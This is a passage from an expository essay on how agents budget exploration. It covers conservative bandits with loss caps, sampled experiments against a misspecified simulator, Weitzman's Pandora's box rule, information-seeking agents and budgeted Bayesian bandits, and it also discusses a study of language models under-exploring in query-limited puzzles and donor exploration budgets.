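This calculation depends on the limits of 0 and 1. Suppose the novel action usually has a value of 8 but once in 1,000 trials has a value of 10,000. Its true average is about 18, well above the familiar 10, but an agent that tried it 63 times would have a 94 percent chance of never seeing the large value and therefore committing to the familiar action.

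Reserving a share of time for exploration also doesn't determine which actions to try. Osband tests his method on a problem called DeepSea, where the agent makes a series of two-way choices and only one sequence leads to the reward. If the agent explores by choosing single steps at random, the number of attempts it needs doubles with each added choice, reaching about a million for 20 choices, so reserving more time hardly helps.

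### Caps on loss

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe the manager of a fictional company, Zonlex, who wants to try new designs for its website. Some might earn much more than the current one, but Zonlex needs cash and can't let its revenue fall more than 10 percent below the usual level at any point. The manager's rule is that after every step t,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · (baseline reward) · t

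where α is the permitted loss, here 0.1. The difference between the two sides is the budget available for exploring.

If the baseline yields 10 per step, the requirement rises by 9. Each baseline step therefore adds 1 to the budget, and a trial that yields 0 uses up 9. After nine baseline steps, the agent can run one such trial and still reach the required total of 90 over ten steps. In the worst case, it can explore in one step out of ten. If it becomes confident that trials yield 8, each one uses up only 1, and it can explore in half of its steps.

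At each step, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, selects the action with the highest plausible average payoff and cautiously estimates what the budget would be afterwards. If that estimate is negative, it takes the baseline action instead. Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler plan: take only the baseline action until the budget covers the most an ordinary learning algorithm might lose. If that loss could be 500, the agent in the example would wait 500 steps, or 5,000 if its cap were 1 percent instead of 10. Waiting multiplies the learner's guaranteed maximum loss relative to the best action, while Conservative UCB only adds a term to it. They prove that no algorithm can avoid adding some term of this kind.

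How much exploration a cap allows depends on what it covers. In most of Wu and colleagues' results, it covers expected rewards, so a run of bad luck could still take Zonlex's actual revenue below 90 percent. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies it to the rewards the agent actually receives, as in the one-in-ten calculation. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires every action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Under that rule, an agent can't use earlier rewards to offset a worse action. With α at 0.1, it could never try an action it knew to have an expected value of 8.

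A cap on loss may also fail to stop exploration that is going well, because an agent that finds an action better than the baseline keeps replenishing its budget. *SHPRR* (2026) adds a limit on the number of trials because the agent it studies explores only to identify a good option.

All these rules compare trials with a baseline, whose value may be uncertain. Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that an agent that allows separately for errors about the baseline and about the new action can count the same error twice. In Cheng's experiments, agents that directly estimated the difference between the new action's value and the baseline's fell back on the baseline much less often.

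*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when an action changes the agent's situation, going back to the baseline may not restore the agent's usual income. If a restaurant tries a new menu and loses half its customers, it will earn less for some time even if it brings the old menu back the next day.

The main weakness is that the agent has to know a trial's worst possible payoff. Suppose it assumes that the worst payoff is 0, makes its first trial at step 10 and loses 100. Its total is now −10 instead of the required 90, and it needs another 100 baseline steps to catch up with the required total. If a trial can ruin the agent, it can't save enough beforehand to cover the loss.

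### Testing on a sample

An agent that runs many similar operations can also limit its losses by exploring in only a few of them. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who manages a chain of shops or a fleet of vending machines with a simulator fitted to past data. The simulator recommends an action for each shop or machine, but demand may have changed since the data were collected.

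They use "exploration" to mean departing from the recommendations on any unit, at any time, with no fixed end. In what they call experimentation, the operator chooses a sample of units and a period in advance and randomly assigns actions to those units, while the other units carry on as before. The operator can therefore use the simulator to estimate what an experiment would cost and reject any that exceeds a budget.

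One of their theorems shows why the operator may need to depart from the recommendations. Suppose a fishing crew catches 10 a day at its usual ground. A second ground would yield 8, but its yield rises by 0.1 for every day the crew stays away. After 20 days, the second ground is as good as the first, but the crew can't tell this from its catches. Over 220 days, the best plan is to switch on day 120, when the second ground yields 20. This plan gains 1,000 over never switching. Over 420 days, the best plan gains 4,000. The loss from never checking grows with the square of the time, and refitting the simulator to the catches from the first ground doesn't help.

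Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss from an experiment is at most the budget plus a term proportional to the number of units tested and to the simulator's errors about the situations and actions involved. This extra term is zero if the simulator is accurate. But the operator experiments because the simulator may be wrong about those actions, so the limit is least reliable when the operator has the most to learn from the experiment.

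They also prove that a small budget limits what the operator can detect. Suppose that trying the other action once loses at least 2 if nothing has changed. A method that gives a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time and detects a real change at least 95 percent of the time must then lose at least 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8 on average when nothing has changed. If the operator allowed a loss of only 0.1 at each of five reviews, or 0.5 in total, a method with the same false alarm rate could detect the change at most 30 percent of the time.

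Parikh and colleagues compared the strategies by simulating 999 vending machines for 1,024 days. When unsold goods kept for several days, mistakes lost little money, and no strategy earned more than about 3 percent above the original simulator's recommendations. The differences were much larger when unsold goods spoiled quickly and demand rose at many machines. A machine that sells out doesn't record how much more it could have sold, so ordinary sales data didn't show the rise. Under these conditions, experiments had a median gain of 72 percent, compared with 51 percent for refitting the simulator to ordinary sales. Thompson sampling gained 50 percent, and another exploration rule based on upper confidence bounds gained 35 percent.

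When mistakes were expensive and nothing had changed, experiments reduced earnings by only about 2 percent. Among the exploring rules, the upper-confidence rule earned 16 to 30 percent less than the original recommendations in worlds without a change, and Thompson sampling earned 87 to 96 percent less. This favours limited experiments if the operator doesn't know whether anything has changed. But Parikh and colleagues ran each exploring rule at only one setting, so a more cautious version might have lost less. Thompson sampling also did best in 8 of the 25 worlds where a change affected many machines and mistakes were expensive.

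The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating the cost, but less useful for choosing the tests. In the worlds where demand had risen unseen at many machines, picking tests at random from the same list worked about as well as choosing them with the simulator.

### Prices for looking

If the agent has probabilities for what each option might pay, it can decide case by case whether looking is worth the cost. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman found the best rule for a problem he named after Pandora. An agent has several closed boxes, each with a prize drawn from a known distribution. Opening a box costs c, and the agent keeps the best prize it has found. Each box has a reservation value z, defined by

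E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

where X is the unknown prize. If the agent already had a prize worth z, the expected improvement from opening the box would exactly equal the cost. Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first and stop once the best prize in hand is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose the agent already has a payoff of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 2 each.

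| | Possible prize | Probability | Expected prize | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 20, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 8 | 15 |
| Box B | 100, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 60 |

The agent should open B first, although its expected prize is lower, and then open A if B is empty. This order gives an expected total of 14.4 after costs. Opening A first gives 14.3, because the agent would sometimes pay to open A and then find the 100 in B. But if the agent had never thought of the 100 and expected B to contain nothing, B's reservation value would be −2, and the agent would leave B closed.

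Osband's rule combines a price of this kind with a falling exploration rate. In the steps that the rate sets aside, the agent considers only actions for which

expected improvement × surprisal ≥ price

Expected improvement is the average amount by which the action might beat the best current estimate, counting cases where it does worse as 0. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's current policy would take the action, so it measures how unusual the action is for the agent rather than how surprising the result might be. If no action meets the threshold, the agent follows its current policy.

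Osband limits surprisal to 10 and sets the price at 0.1. An agent that almost always takes the best-looking action therefore tries another only if its expected improvement is at least 0.01. If an untried option's average payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its expected improvement falls below 0.01 once the agent has an option worth about 0.86. The agent then ignores all untried options, even if there are thousands. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the agent's total loss relative to the best option stayed nearly flat as the number of options grew. Thompson sampling and random exploration at the same falling rate did worse with more options.

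The right price depends on how long the agent will use what it finds. In a simpler model where one trial reveals an option's value, Osband's formula gives a price of 5/T for these payoffs, where T is the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds, the price would be 0.005, and the agent would search until it found an option worth about 0.97. A price of 0.1 would suit a horizon of 50 rounds. Osband describes a fixed price as a way to settle for a good enough option, but warns that it can end exploration too early when the payoff distribution is less favourable. He has no general limit on the resulting loss.

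Neither price rule helps with outcomes outside the model, because expected improvement counts only the payoffs on the agent's list.

### Information for its own sake

In their 2019 preprint *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen propose that an agent should pursue information and reward as separate goals. A bee might visit unfamiliar parts of a meadow to learn its layout, whether or not it expects to find flowers there. In their theory, the value of an observation depends only on how much it changes the agent's memory. An observation has no value if it changes nothing or if the agent can't learn from it.

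The agent switches between the two goals by comparing its latest results. It seeks information next if

information gained last time − η > reward received last time

and seeks reward otherwise. The number η is a boredom threshold, which stops the agent from exploring for the sake of tiny gains. Because the agent doesn't need to expect any reward from exploring, it doesn't need a probability or a utility for what it might find.

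Peterson and Verstynen tested the rule on four simulated bandit problems, including one with 121 arms. Their agent collected about as much reward as the standard methods on three of them and more on the fourth, where the best arm gave a reward only 2 percent of the time and the others 1 percent. By their measure, the agent also had little or no regret. They limit the theory to rewards of 0 or 1 and to a finite set of possible observations.

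With rewards of 0 or 1, the agent explores mainly after failing to get a reward, because after a reward of 1 it explores only if its information gain is more than 1. This rule works badly for the tribe if a sunrise counts as a reward of 1. The tribe then gets the full reward every morning and learns nothing new from it, so the rule never leads it to explore. Peterson and Verstynen exclude this case by assuming that reward is never certain.

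The comparison also depends on the units of information. Suppose the last observation provided 0.8 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and the last reward was 1. With η at 0, the agent seeks reward. The same information is 1.15 bits, so an agent using bits would seek information instead. Choosing the units and η therefore means deciding how much reward a given amount of information is worth.

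### A budget spent before the choice

Sometimes the agent can finish exploring before its choice has consequences. For example, a company might test several AI models on a limited number of tasks and then adopt one. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) studies this kind of problem. The agent can make T trials, whose payoffs don't count, and then chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

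Finding the best sequence of trials generally takes exponential time. Guha gives a fast algorithm that always achieves at least 43 percent of the best possible expected result, up from the one third that earlier work had guaranteed. A second algorithm approaches 63 percent when the achievable payoff isn't too small relative to the number of trials.

These percentages compare the algorithm with the best use of the same budget, which may still achieve little. Suppose there are 100 options, each with a 1 percent chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth 0, and one trial reveals an option's value. The chance that at least one option is good is 63 percent. Even a perfect agent with 50 trials, which guesses at an untested option if they all fail, ends up with a good one only 40 percent of the time. If each option instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being good, the agent would succeed about 0.5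 percent of the time.

Guha also shows how to calculate an upper limit on what further trials could add, so that the agent can stop early without losing much. Like the algorithms, this limit requires a prior for every option, so it covers only the options and payoffs on the agent's list.

### Allowances spent on something else

Reserving trials for exploration doesn't ensure that the agent will use them to explore. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a puzzle. In one puzzle, the model had 36 or 48 queries. For each query, it chose a number between 0 and 10 and received the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve had seven broad, low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. The model's score was the greatest height it found, as a share of the curve's maximum.

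The models used all their queries, but they often spent most of them near the first hill they found. With 48 queries, GPT-5 averaged 0.72. A simple program that spread 80 percent of its queries across the whole range and used the rest to search around the best result averaged 0.97. Simple programs also beat every model on average in two other kinds of puzzle, although one small model came close in a tree-search puzzle. Larger query allowances improved the programs' scores more than the models'.

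Splitting the same query budget into separate runs often helped. In the tree puzzle, GPT-5 averaged 0.63 with a single run of 48 queries and 0.94 with the best of four runs of 12. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that an ideal searcher would gain nothing from splitting, so the improvement suggests that the models were committing too early. Regular summaries that pointed out unexplored areas also raised one model's scores. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models may explore better.

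The simple program succeeded partly because it reserved most of its queries for places it had no particular reason to prefer. A company that sets aside a tenth of its staff's time for exploration could make a similar rule, such as barring staff from using that time to improve existing products.

### How large a donor's budget should be

Some advocates of exploratory philanthropy argue that a donor's exploration budget should grow with the amount of money the findings could redirect. Suppose a year of research costs $5 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding a charity that does 50 percent more good per dollar. A foundation with $100 million would have $95 million left to give, so the expected improvement is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 95 = $9.5 million, which is more than the research costs. For a donor with $20 million, the improvement is worth only $1.5 million, and the research breaks even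 for a donor with $55 million.

The argument is stronger if existing charities can't use much more money, since a large donor will then run out of good options unless it finds others. Exploring can also mean founding new organisations instead of evaluating existing ones. Many of the new organisations will fail, and donors may find failed grants hard to accept. A budget agreed in advance makes it easier for staff to take such risks, because they don't have to defend each failure separately.

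This is still an ordinary value-of-information calculation, and it depends on the 20 percent and 50 percent figures. It supports spending more on exploration when more money is at stake, but a foundation hoping to discover a cause nobody has thought of has no obvious source for either figure.

### Does every budget set a price on the unknown?

A critic could say that reserving a budget only hides the valuation that the agent couldn't make. If the agent gives up 2 in ordinary value for a trial, it acts as if the chance of a surprise were worth at least 2. In the one-period version of the 10-against-8 example, if that chance is 0.1, the agent acts as if v\* were at least 28.

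The other implications of a 10 percent share depend on how quickly trials become less promising. If the chance of a surprise stays at 0.1, an agent should explore at every step when its v\* is above 28 and never when it is below 28. Exploring in 10 percent of steps, or in 1 or 50 percent, makes sense only if v\* is exactly 28.

Suppose instead that the chance falls to 1/(n + 10) after n trials without a surprise. An agent that reserves 10 steps out of 100 will make a tenth trial, when the chance is 1/19, but not an eleventh, when it would be 1/20. By the one-period formula, the tenth trial is worthwhile if v\* is above 46 and the eleventh if v\* is above 48, so the 10 percent share implies a v\* between those values. Over 1,000 steps, the same share implies a v\* between 226 and 228. The increase can be reasonable, since a discovery is worth more to an agent that has longer to use it, but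 an agent that simply chose 10 percent may not have intended it.

Not every rule implies a single value for exploration, though the critic is right that an agent can't explore without acting as if exploration had some value. If the agent is allowed at most 10 trials and makes all 10, its v\* is at least 46 and could be a million. If it must make at least 10 and makes exactly 10, its v\* is at most 48 and could be far below zero. We can infer both limits only from a share that the agent would neither raise nor lower.

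Even an agent that set its budget in some other way benefits from calculating how much reward the budget gives up, because it can compare that amount with what its past surprises were worth. An agent with no such record can still calculate that ten trials in 100 steps give up 20 of the 1,000 units of reward it would otherwise earn, and decide whether that loss is acceptable.
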